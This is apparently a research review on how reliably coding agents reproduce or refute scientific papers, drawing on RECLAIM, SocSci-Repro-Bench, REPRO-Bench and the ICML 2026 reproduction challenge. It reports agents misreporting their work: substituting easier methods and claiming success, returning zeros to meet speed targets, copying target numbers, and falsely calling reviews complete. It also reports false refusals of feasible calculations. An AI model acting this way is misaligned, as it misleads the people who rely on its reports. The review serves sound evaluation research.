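These counts include runs in which the agent admitted failing, so they don't show how many unsupported claims each type produced. They do suggest that copying is a small part of the problem. Besides the nine runs in the table, the auditor raised only five flags for repeating a number from the paper's text and one for writing a result directly into the code.

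Measuring the wrong artifact is harder to spot because everything the agent runs will work. The agent might download a model trained at a different scale or test on a different part of the dataset. For seven of the papers, the released model's documentation or settings file disagrees with the paper, so even an agent that follows the release carefully can measure the wrong thing. The stronger pair made this mistake about as often as the weaker pair.

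Agents that run the wrong experiment often replace the paper's method with something easier that scores better. One paper described a momentum rule for training a compressed image classifier and reported 79.01% accuracy, but released no code. The Muse Spark agent implemented the rule as printed and got about 12% after two passes through the data. A standard optimizer got about 83%. The agent then trained a compressed network with the standard optimizer, reached 89.26%, and reported the result as reproduced. The auditor gave it 0 because the agent had run something close to the baseline that the paper argues against.

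Another paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention blocks, which relate words to one another, with a simpler calculation. When a faithful version missed the speed target, the MiniMax agent made an even cruder substitution and had the blocks return zeros. This is faster still, but it skips the calculation the paper proposes.

An agent that rebuilds a paper's method without checking its work can produce a false success as well as a false failure, since a bug may push its result above the target. Of these 63 cases, 38 were in the Reimplement tier, which has no released code to compare with.

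Outward signs of care only partly separate good runs from bad ones. Agents ran a small trial before the main experiment in 45 of the 73 confirmed runs (62%) and 148 of the 299 failed ones (49%). Using the authors' own script was a somewhat better sign. Agents did so in 58 of the confirmed runs (79%) and 160 of the failed ones (54%). A reader who sees either sign in a report still needs to check which experiment the agent ran.

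RECLAIM leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and the newest closed models might report their work more accurately than the agents it tested. With only one attempt per paper, small differences between agents are also unreliable. MiniMax's surplus of claims is too large to come from a few unusual runs, but the study can't show whether DeepSeek's caution is typical of stronger agents.

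### Do frontier models overclaim too?

Evidence from other tasks suggests that agents can overstate the work they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave folders of files to twelve models to review, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs before sign-off. The agents had to report how they had scoped the review, and they could have read every file.

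In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. This measure is lenient, since seeing a single line unique to a file counted as reading it. Agents called the review complete in 52.8% of these cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The first two groups are misleading and together make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

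The 80.4% is a share of incomplete runs and RECLAIM's 49% is a share of claims, so they aren't comparable. A closer match to RECLAIM's figure is the share of completeness claims that were false, which was at least 53%. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, and they read from every file in only 366, so at most 366 claims of completeness could have been true. The tasks are so different that the similarity to RECLAIM may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that leaving out frontier models made RECLAIM's agents look unusually bad.

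Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that left a review incomplete were no less likely to mislead about it.

These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead on ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and they made the folders large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Skipping a file is also easier to hide than skipping an experiment, which normally leaves the agent without a number to report. A reproduction agent, however, could copy that number from the paper.

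Work on coding agents suggests that when their reports are wrong, they tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

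That makes an agent's reports of failure more credible than its reports of success, but it does not make the agent more reliable when it attributes a failure to the paper.

Some agents overstate their success because they check too little, not because they did no work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69% of the unfaithful claims it examined, as overstating success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done. This resembles measuring the wrong artifact, where the agent does real work that doesn't answer the request.

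According to Smyth and colleagues, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) also studied agents' claims of completion, comparing them with the state in which the agents left their environments. That comparison works well when the task has a definite end state, such as a changed file or a completed booking. A reproduction has no such end state, because a folder containing the right number looks the same whether the agent measured the number or copied it.

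One possible cause is training against a grader that can't distinguish finished work from a convincing description of it, so that admitting a gap lowers the score. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and said it had reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

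### Can a system require evidence before it accepts success?

Since an agent's final message is unreliable, one response is to ignore it and accept a reproduction only when the files contain the evidence. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, built a workflow that does this. The agent gets the paper's source text and any data, but may not use the authors' code. It works through these steps:

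1. It lists the paper's computational results as targets and chooses an acceptance rule for each, such as how close a number must be or what shape a curve must have.
2. It writes the method from the paper and runs the experiments.
3. For each target, it saves the output, a record of the run, the code and settings behind it, and a comparison with the paper.
4. Programs outside the agent check these records. The workflow counts as complete only when every target on the list has accepted evidence and the final report covers it.

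The checks also compare file hashes (digital fingerprints) to detect figures the agent copied from the paper. A hash changes when the file changes, so an agent could defeat this check by cropping or resaving a figure. Hans and Bilionis say they saw no copying of this kind.

They ran the workflow twelve times on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover scientific equations. All twelve runs passed, and the agents matched all 158 targets. This is much better than any agent's record in RECLAIM, but the tasks differ in almost every respect. The four papers are a small, chosen set, one of them by Bilionis and a coauthor, and the agents picked their own targets and acceptance rules. In repeated runs on the same paper, the agents divided it into different targets, came closer to or further from its numbers, and used different rules for accepting evidence.

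The workflow should prevent some of the mistakes in RECLAIM. An agent that copied a number from the authors' files would have no run to attach to it, and an agent that forgot a target on its list could not finish. The workflow would be less effective against an agent that ran the wrong experiment and misunderstood what it had run. The Muse Spark agent that reached 89.26% had logs, code and a real measurement. If it had chosen "at least 79.01%" as its acceptance rule, its result would have passed, and only checking the method against the paper would have exposed the substitution.

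Smyth and colleagues could catch unread files because they knew which files each agent was supposed to read. In the workflow, however, the agent decides which of the paper's claims to list, so leaving out a difficult result would make completion easier. RECLAIM avoids this problem by fixing the target before the run and keeping the grading rules out of the agent's control.

The 158 matches cannot show that the workflow rejects unsound results. As in CORE-Bench, none of the results were known to be unsound, so a program that accepted every result without checking would also have scored 158 out of 158.

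That test is useful because papers often omit settings, and the workflow tells the agent to treat the missing details as hypotheses to try out. This is a sensible way to recover the original settings when the result is sound, but if the result is unsound, an agent that keeps trying settings until something matches may eventually get the paper's number by chance. The workflow does let the agent leave a target unmatched and record why, but then the run never counts as complete. An agent trying to complete the run therefore has a reason to keep searching, loosen the rule or drop the target.

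A better test would include results that the experimenters know to be unsound, without telling the agent which ones they are. If the workflow rejected all of 30 such results, taken from different papers, its false confirmation rate could still be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to below 5% would take 59 rejections without a mistake. The test would also need sound results, because otherwise a workflow that rejected everything would pass.

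## What do agents say when a result is known not to be reproducible?

The best tests that include known failures come from social science. One contains questions that nobody can answer from the released files, another contains papers that experts could not reproduce, and a third contains claims that failed when researchers tested them on new data. Nobody seems to have published such a test for agents that reproduce machine-learning papers, so the social-science tests give only indirect evidence about those agents.

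### Questions with no data behind them

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 questions about the results of 54 papers. For 211 of the questions, the researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the paper every time. The other 10 concern results whose data was never released, so the correct answer is "No Data".

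One of the papers estimated the share of people who cheat on surveys, using a German and an American sample. Only the German sample is public, so an agent can calculate the German share (0.236) but not the American one. The question about each share includes an instruction to answer "No Data" if the agent lacks the data, so the wording doesn't reveal which share can't be calculated.

An agent that gives a number for an impossible question has made an unsupported confirmation, even if the number happens to be correct.

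The team tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents got each paper's code and data without its title, its authors' names or any saved results, and they had no web access. In two other conditions they also got the paper as a PDF, with either the ordinary prompt or one that encouraged agreement with the paper. The table shows the share of correct answers over three runs. The figures for answerable questions are calculated from the published scores on all questions and on the impossible ones.

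| What the agent got | Claude Code, answerable | Claude Code, impossible | Codex, answerable | Codex, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 96% | 63% | 64% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and confirmatory prompt | 95% | 70% | 75% | 60% |

Without the paper, both agents recognized every impossible question in every run. There were only ten such questions, so the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Codex's perfect score is less impressive than Claude Code's because Codex failed to produce an answer to 18% of all the questions, while Claude Code always produced one. An agent that could run nothing and always blamed missing data would also score 100% on these ten.

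When given the paper, Claude Code gave a wrong answer to the impossible questions in 11 of 30 attempts, and Codex did so in 3 of 30. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to take the expected number from the PDF instead of reporting that the data were missing.

Giving the agents the paper still raised both of their overall scores, because only 10 of the 221 questions were impossible. With the paper, Claude Code scored about 3 points higher on the answerable questions and 37 points lower on the impossible ones. If more than about 7% of the questions had been impossible, the paper would have lowered Claude Code's overall score.

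Even the gain on answerable questions may not mean that agents reproduced more results. The right answers all match the paper, so an agent could pass by copying them. The PDF may also have helped agents do the work, by explaining which files to run and in what order. The share of questions that Codex left unanswered fell from 18% to 12%. The scores can't distinguish copying from better reproduction.

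### Did the agents remember the papers?

An agent could also know the expected number from its training. To check this, the team asked both agents to identify the papers from the anonymized files. Claude Code correctly named the title, authors, journal and year for 11% of the papers, and Codex did so for none. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended. Claude Code scored 93% on the older papers and 96% on the newer ones.

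These checks make widespread memorization unlikely, although an agent might remember a number without being able to name its source. The impossible questions provide further evidence. If the agents remembered the published numbers, they did not use them to fill the gaps until someone gave them the paper.

However, agents may score higher when they can see a paper's title and authors. On the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench, which includes only reproducible papers, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% with titles and authors visible. Without them, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex 77%. A benchmark that shows titles and authors may therefore partly measure what agents recall about the papers.

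### What happens when the prompt asks for agreement?

The confirmatory prompt in the last row of the table reads like a reasonable request from a lead researcher. It contains a mention of transparency about uncertainty, followed by instructions for the agent to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to those in the paper.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that this framing made both agents worse at recognizing impossible questions. The evidence for Codex is fairly good, since its score fell from 90% with the paper alone to 60% with the paper and the new prompt. For Claude Code, they compare the 70% it scored with the paper and the new prompt to the 100% it scored without the paper, which mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the paper. Claude Code had already fallen to 63% with the paper alone, so the new prompt did not visibly lower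 its score.

Codex also answered more of the answerable questions correctly under the new prompt and almost never gave up. The team suggests that the pressure made it persist through errors, which is plausible, but copying more numbers from the paper would also have raised its score.

An agent that can see the expected number can reach it without a faithful reproduction, either by copying it or by trying different analyses until one produces it. The impossible questions mainly test for copying, because the agent has no data to analyse.

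An auditor can catch copying by checking whether the reported number came from a logged run. Searching through analyses is harder to catch because the final number does come from a real run. The auditor would need to know how many analyses the agent tried and why it chose the one it reported.

### Can a prompt change the verdict without changing the numbers?

In a related experiment, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex plenty of data and freedom to search for results. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. This was a new analysis rather than a reproduction, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

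Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of the 20 neutral runs and 18 of the 20 confirmatory ones. But the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, well within the uncertainty. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

Claude Code reached most of its new verdicts in runs where its plan had no rule for what would count as support. There were 12 such runs under the confirmatory prompt, and at least 10 of them ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, 9 runs also lacked a rule, but only 2 of them ended in support. A missing rule therefore seems to do little harm unless the agent is asked for a particular answer.

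A milder prompt, which told the agent that it was a researcher who believed the hypothesis, had much less effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5, and Codex's from 3 to 4. The instruction to select results seems to affect verdicts more than knowing what someone hopes to find.

The same study also has a small example of agents not copying an error. They tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier paper on immigration, which gives one coefficient two stars for statistical significance although its test statistic justifies only one. Even agents that had full access to the original materials and matched the paper everywhere else disagreed with it on that entry. Unlike the agents facing impossible questions, they had code and data that gave the right answer.

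In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), an auditing agent checks the data and code whenever a reproduced estimate differs from the published one by more than 10%, apart from rounding differences. The agent may fix errors, but it may not search for other analyses that come closer to the paper's result. This rule is sensible but leaves a bias, because this audit doesn't cover mistakes that happen to produce the published number.

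### Papers that experts could not reproduce

Missing data are a fairly obvious obstacle, but often the code runs and calculates the wrong thing. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of housing discrimination whose code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Correcting this changed the main findings substantially.

REPRO-Bench consists of 112 social-science papers for which human experts had published reproduction reports. The agent gets the paper, its code and data, and a list of the main findings, and gives a score from 1 to 4. The team derived the correct scores from the experts' reports:

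- 1 (20 papers): the main findings are irreproducible.
- 2 (36 papers): the code has minor errors or inconsistencies that don't change the main findings.
- 3 (8 papers): the only problems are in presentation, such as rounding.
- 4 (48 papers): the main findings are fully reproducible.

The first three agents tested all ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and did worse than random guessing, partly because they often failed to save a valid score, which counted as wrong. Hu and colleagues then built REPRO-Agent, which follows a set workflow and has instructions about common mistakes. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, did better by using separate GPT-4o agents for setup, execution and scoring.

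| Method | Correct scores out of 112 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, counting misplaced score files | 12 | 10.7% |
| AutoGPT | 23 | 20.5% |
| CORE-Agent | 24 | 21.4% |
| Random guessing | 28 on average | 25.0% |
| REPRO-Agent | 41 | 36.6% |
| Always answering 4 | 48 | 42.9% |
| PaperRepro | 50 | 44.6% |

PaperRepro got only two more papers right than the rule "always answer 4", and REPRO-Agent did worse than the rule. Part of REPRO-Agent's improvement may also come from an instruction to write a dummy score before doing any work. This ensures a valid file, but if the agent then fails, the dummy score is left as its verdict even though no evidence supports it.

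Zhang and colleagues checked all 112 papers again and corrected 13 wrong reference scores. With these corrections, PaperRepro scored 50.9%, compared with 45.5% for always answering 4. They also grouped the papers by how hard the code was to run. On the easiest 28, PaperRepro scored 75%, compared with 61% for always giving the most common score. Both scored 56% on the middle group. On the hardest 48, PaperRepro scored 33%, compared with 38% for always answering 2.

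### Which way did PaperRepro's errors run?

A program that always answers 4 would confirm every irreproducible paper, whereas PaperRepro recognized most of them as irreproducible. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. Zhang and colleagues report what share of each kind of paper received each score, and the counts below are calculated from those shares. The table treats scores of 2 to 4 as confirmations because the main findings hold in all three cases.

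| PaperRepro's score | 20 irreproducible papers | 92 papers whose main findings hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 32 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 60 |

The false confirmation rate is 3 in 20 (15%), and the false refutation rate is 32 in 92 (35%). The first rate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 irreproducible papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Both rates are rarely available for the same agent on the same set of papers, as they are here.

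A confirmation from PaperRepro was right in 60 of 63 cases, while a score of 1 was right in 17 of 49. Both rates depend on the mix of papers tested. Hu and colleagues deliberately added papers with known problems, so the share of irreproducible papers in their sample is a poor guide to the share in social science generally.

Some of the 17 correct refutations were probably lucky. In 24 of the 32 false refutations, PaperRepro couldn't set up the software, ran the wrong scripts or ran them in the wrong order, failed to repair the code, or ran out of time. The scale has no score for "could not test", so the agent scored these papers as irreproducible when its own attempt failed. The same thing presumably happened with some papers that really were irreproducible. If PaperRepro wrongly failed those papers at the same 35% rate as reproducible ones, about 7 of the 17 would have received a 1 whether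 or not it found the real problem.

An "inconclusive" option would therefore lower the false refutation rate but also remove some apparent successes. If PaperRepro had used it in those 24 cases, its false refutation rate would have been 8 in 92, or about 9%.

The earlier agents made both kinds of mistakes too. Hu and colleagues read the logs of cases in which an agent gave an irreproducible paper a score of 4. The agent had both inspected the code and compared its results with the paper's in only 42% of these cases. When agents gave fully reproducible papers a 1, the most common cause was failing to find a file. For one paper, two agents reported that data were missing when the data were in another folder.

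Current agents would surely run more of this code. Claude Code's results on SocSci-Repro-Bench suggest that a newer model would avoid many of PaperRepro's setup failures. It is less clear whether newer models are also better at noticing when working code calculates the wrong thing, because SocSci-Repro-Bench includes no such cases.

### Claims that failed on new data

A result can be reproducible from the original data and still fail on new data, perhaps because the first sample was unusual. An agent that confirms the original calculation in that case has not made a mistake. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests replication on new data with 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences.

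Human teams had tested each claim on new data, using criteria they set in advance. By the paper's count, 20 claims met the criteria and 19 did not. In the main test, the agent got the new data and the human team's code, planned and ran the analysis, and decided whether the claim met the criteria. An inconclusive verdict counted as wrong.

GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 77% of the claims, o3 on 67%, GPT-4o on 62% and GPT-5-mini on 49%. Always answering "criteria met" would have scored 51%. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95% on running the analyses, so the 10-point gap in agreement came from something other than getting the code to run.

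Nguyen and colleagues don't publish a table of which claims each model got wrong, but their averages for precision and recall limit the possibilities. The averages fit a split of 21 and 18 claims, but not 20 and 19, with GPT-5 wrong on 7 of the 21 and 2 of the 18. Because the averages treat both groups alike, they don't show which group is the reproducible claims and which is the failed ones. GPT-5 may therefore have wrongly passed either 2 of 18 failed claims (11%) or 7 of 21 (33%).

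One error in the logs would be easy to miss in any field. While translating a script from R to Python, an agent running GPT-4o left out the step that loads the dataset, and the script crashed. To fix this, the agent loaded "data_clean" instead of "data_clean_5pct", the file used in the original script. Both files existed, so the new script ran without an error and led to the wrong conclusion.

### Planted faults and machine learning

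The closest test with planted faults involves auditing work by reading it. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied a system that combines fixed checks with a language model that reads the work. One check traces every number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results file or run log. In another 25 cases, the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong result, and the check flagged none. The model flagged 23 of these 25 cases and identified the actual fault in 21.

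A log is therefore good evidence only if the agent could not have written a false number into it. Rerunning the experiment would expose a fabricated number, but checking the report against the log would not.

The model reader also flagged many correct programs. On programs for scientific problems, with eight readings of each program and a task description that Dong had narrowed, it flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. With the original description, it flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones. Some of the programs counted as correct may have had defects that the tests missed, so the false alarm rates are uncertain.

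Other tests include errors but don't show what agents say when a result is known not to be reproducible. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) describes 130 cases with errors inserted into working code, but the underlying papers are all reproducible and the agent's task is to repair the code. In SPOT, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues describe, agents look for real errors in published papers without reproducing the work.

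Agents that reproduce machine-learning papers are probably also tempted to copy the target number, because they normally get the paper that contains it. Salunkhe and colleagues found little copying in RECLAIM, but they had screened out papers without essential materials, so an honest attempt was usually possible. Copying could be much more common on machine-learning papers that nobody can reproduce from the released materials.

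Missing data may lead to different mistakes in machine learning than in survey research. An agent has no substitute for a private survey sample, but it can often download a dataset or trained model similar to the missing one, run a real experiment on it and report a number that looks like a reproduction. A question whose correct answer is "No Data" would then test whether the agent discloses the substitution, as well as whether it copies the paper's result.

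Agents also have more room to search for a matching result in machine learning, because a training run can change with its random seed, while the answerable questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench gave the same result every time. Suppose that a paper's number is too high, but one run in five lands within the tolerance by luck. An agent that reports its first run has a 20% chance of a false confirmation. If it instead tries five seeds and reports the best match, the chance rises to 67%, and it would still have a genuine log for the run it reports.

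## How often are agents' refutations wrong?

About two-thirds of PaperRepro's refutations of social-science papers were wrong. Nobody seems to have measured that share, or the false refutation rate, for agents that reproduce machine-learning papers. RECLAIM's few unclaimed successes are only weak evidence. Better evidence comes from a large public challenge, where people examined some of the refutations, and from audits whose findings went to experts or to the papers' authors.

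### The ICML 2026 challenge

From July 15 to August 2, 2026, 1,221 participants in Hugging Face's challenge used coding agents to produce 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Abid (2026), in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, puts the number of claims at 35,908, or about five per logbook, and reports these overlapping outcomes:

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
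| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

The 23% is not the share of papers with errors, because agents can also falsify sound claims by mistake. The average paper had three logbooks with about five claims each, or about 15 tests. If every claim were sound and agents wrongly falsified 2% of them, with independent mistakes, about 26% of papers with 15 tests would still get at least one false refutation.

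Some of the errors that agents found were real. Several authors confirmed the findings about their papers and began corrections. The confirmed problems in the challenge include:

- a flawed theorem about robustness
- counterexamples that appear only late in a run, which short experiments had missed
- a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that differed between the theory and the code
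- an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long

Other falsifications failed on review. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organisers withdrew after discovering that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. The organisers also committed to reviewing the winners' logbooks themselves, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). But prize candidates and findings sent to an author are not a random sample, so even a full count of these reviews' results would not give an error rate for the other falsifications.

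Disagreements between agents cover many more cases. The commenter who replied to ProCreations counted 405 claims with both verdicts in 240 papers, which is close to Abid's 242 and makes the count more credible. ProCreations, who finished second, had 267 falsifications, and another agent had earned a "verified" verdict on 142 of those claims. If ProCreations was wrong in half of those disputes, 71 of the 267 falsifications (27%) were false, plus any mistakes among the 125 that nobody contradicted. Half is a guess, because nobody seems to have settled the disputes.

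### Refuting a paper with its own tables

Some refutations need no experiment. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations rejected all six listed claims from a paper on REL, a benchmark that tests how well language models reason about relations. The agent recalculated the paper's own numbers without querying a model or using a GPU, and its scripts take a few seconds to run. Four of the claims concern changes in accuracy:

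| Claim as listed in the logbook | The agent's recalculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on REL-A falls by 45% | It falls by 26.1 percentage points, or 35% |
| Accuracy on REL-B1 falls by 93% | It falls by 91% |
| Accuracy on REL-C falls by 39.7% | It falls by 39.7 percentage points, or 60% |
| Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 adds 2–3% | It adds 5–16% |

The REL-C refutation depends on the word "points", which is missing from the listed claim. The two recalculated figures imply that accuracy fell from about 65.7% to 26.0%, a drop of 39.7 percentage points, or 60% of the starting accuracy. The logbook's folder name for this claim includes "39-7-point-decrease", which would be correct. The challenge worked from claims extracted from the papers, so the word could have been dropped by mistake during extraction. In that case the agent has refuted the listed claim but not the paper.

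The REL-B1 refutation is also weak. The recalculated 91% is within 5% of the listed 93%, so it would count as a match under RECLAIM's default tolerance. For the token limit, the agent's own significance test gave a p-value of 0.44, so chance could easily explain the gain.

None of these corrections overturns the paper's broader finding that accuracy falls as the problems get harder, and on REL-C the drop is larger than the listed claim states. The sixth refutation matters more. The listed claim says three scores apply only to cases where a quantity *N* is below 20, but the agent found that they are averages over all values of *N* and that the ranking reverses below 20.

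The calculations look careful. The agent had to read some values off figures, so it checked its readings against numbers printed elsewhere in the paper and found that the largest error was 0.41 points. It also checked that 124 accuracies in the tables each matched a whole number of correct answers out of 125. A person can rerun all of this quickly, which leaves time to examine the wording of the claim, where the verdict is most likely to go wrong.

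### A test that cannot settle the claim

Jude Ighomena's logbooks for the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* show a different problem. One covers a paper reporting that its method for running language models on very long texts needs about a sixth of the usual peak memory. The agent could only query a finished model, so it couldn't measure memory use. Instead, it gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems, with two attempts at each, and the model got 30% right. The agent labelled the memory claim "toy" and described its results as "directionally consistent with the paper's claim".

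This experiment did not measure memory, and the model it tested did not use the paper's method, so no score on the ten problems could have supported or refuted the claim. The agent reported mild support, but a "falsified" verdict would have been just as baseless.

The same participant applied the test to another paper in the challenge, on recommending AI agents to users. This time the model solved four of five problems, and the logbook includes an estimate that the work would earn five points. The model's scores of 30% and 80% on one set of problems also show how little can be learned from such small samples, even about its mathematical ability.

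A scaled-down experiment is more useful when it measures the quantity the claim is about. If a method is supposed to save memory, an agent can measure memory use on a smaller model. Finding no saving there is still weak evidence against a claim about large models, because the saving might appear only with long texts.

### Two agents and one boundary

A small test can refute a claim that is supposed to hold throughout a range, since one counterexample is enough. One such claim is the mathematical one on which two agents reached opposite verdicts, Corollary 5.6 in a paper on balancing learning rates (the sizes of the training steps) across the layers of a neural network.

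The corollary covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 for networks of 60 different widths. In every case the balanced choice was a local maximum, which contradicts the corollary. A participant called AceVikings tested α = 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths, and the results agreed with the corollary. That agent's result at 0.66 did not match, but it attributed the mismatch to slow convergence.

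The automated judge, which runs on GLM-5.2, accepted both logbooks because it grades each one on its own evidence. Its verdict therefore doesn't show whether the paper is correct.

If ProCreations calculated correctly, the corollary is false as stated, even if it holds at 0.5. Excluding the endpoint, 2/3, from the range might repair it. But if AceVikings' miss at 0.66 is real, that won't be enough, because 0.66 is slightly below 2/3. Settling this should take little computation. Tang, another participant, reproduced the paper on an ordinary processor using exact formulas for two training steps, so a checker could calculate what happens at 0.66 instead of waiting for training to converge.

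### What equal points reward

Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a logbook earned 2 points for each claim fully reproduced or fully falsified, 1 point for a toy-scale reproduction, and nothing otherwise. Giving equal points for full reproduction and full falsification removed one source of bias, the incentive to agree with the paper. In the social-science experiments, by contrast, prompting for agreement made some agents' verdicts less reliable.

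The rules gave agents a reason to avoid "inconclusive". Suppose an agent rebuilds a method, gets a lower result than the paper reports and can't tell whether its own code has a bug. The honest verdict, "inconclusive", earns no points. If the agent presents the shortfall as a falsification, it earns 2 points if the judge accepts the claim and loses none if the judge doesn't. Even with a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, the expected score is 0.2 points.

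The two leading participants had very few inconclusive verdicts, according to the commenter's reconstruction of the leaderboard:

| Participant | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa (first) | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 |
| ProCreations (second) | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 |

Only 26 of their 3,883 claims (0.7%) were inconclusive. The share is this low partly because participants with many inconclusive claims would not have reached the top of the leaderboard. Falsifying more claims gave no advantage. The 58-point gap between the two came entirely from toy and inconclusive verdicts and from one having one more claim judged than the other.

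The points also rewarded submitting many logbooks. ProCreations had 352 counted logbooks from a 19-day challenge, or more than 18 a day, which leaves a person little time to examine each one. Recalculating a table in seconds could earn as many points as a faithful training run that took days.

Two other rules could have increased the number of false refutations. Hugging Face required agents to attempt a reproduction even when a paper had no released code or data, and a rebuilt method can fail because of the agent's own bugs. Agents could also get full credit after replacing a costly commercial model with a similar open one, if the model was not the paper's main contribution. A score lower than the paper's might then come from the replacement.

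Deducting points for mistakes would change the incentive. If a wrong verdict lost an agent 6 points, an agent with a probability *p* of being right would gain an average of 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) points by giving a verdict. This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so a less confident agent would do better to answer "inconclusive". The penalty would work only if organisers checked enough verdicts to catch the wrong ones. In the challenge, they froze all verdicts at the deadline, and only entries for the two special prizes, including one for the best falsification, had to include a full record of the agent's work.

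### Calculations that agents called impossible

Agents sometimes report that they can't test a claim when they can. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) calls these reports false refusals. The study's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reproduced physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. In early runs, they often skipped a calculation because they wrongly concluded that the program couldn't do it.

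Huang added two short text files, one explaining the program's commands and one giving advice on choosing pseudopotentials, the simplified descriptions of atoms that the program needs. A new rule required agents to read the files before declaring anything impossible. On the same 15 papers, with the same model and computing power, the false refusals disappeared. Agents also tried to calculate atomic vibrations for five papers, up from three.

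An increase of two papers could easily be due to chance. Huang introduced the files and the rule together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that missing knowledge about a tool can look like a limit of the tool, and that correcting this can take little effort.

A false refusal is an inconclusive verdict, but it is counted as a refutation when the scoring scale has no option for "could not test", as with PaperRepro. False refusals can also make an agent's record look better than it is. Across 111 papers, Huang's agents came within 5% of the published value for 76% of 571 numbers, but this result covers only claims that the agents themselves had declared within their scope.

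Something similar may have happened in Ighomena's logbook on long texts. One theorem states that the method exactly computes a certain gradient, a quantity that guides training. The agent marked the theorem as inconclusive because it could only query a finished model. But an agent with an ordinary computer could have built a tiny network and compared the method's gradient with the true one, which might have exposed an error in the theorem, though it couldn't have proved the theorem.

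### Discrepancies between papers and their code

The lowest error rate comes from an audit that mostly avoids judging whether results hold. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, which compares a paper's claims with its code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers, and it could retrieve code for 87 of them.

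AuditOwl found 609 discrepancies and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Each finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, and about half include a check that a person can run. Before reporting a finding, the system tries to disprove it in a second pass.

Eleven machine-learning researchers evaluated 120 findings from 30 papers. They judged 2 findings (1.7%) incorrect and 10% incorrect or trivial. The 95% confidence interval for the share of incorrect findings extends to about 6%, or slightly higher if mistakes cluster in particular papers. If the sample is typical, about 10 of the 609 findings are wrong and about 50 are trivial.

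Most of the findings concern incomplete code or a mismatch between the paper's description and the code. A paper can have either problem and still report a sound result, as with the RECLAIM script that ran with the wrong setting until the agent fixed it. An AuditOwl report of such a mismatch would be correct, but it would not refute the result. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents wrongly reject results.

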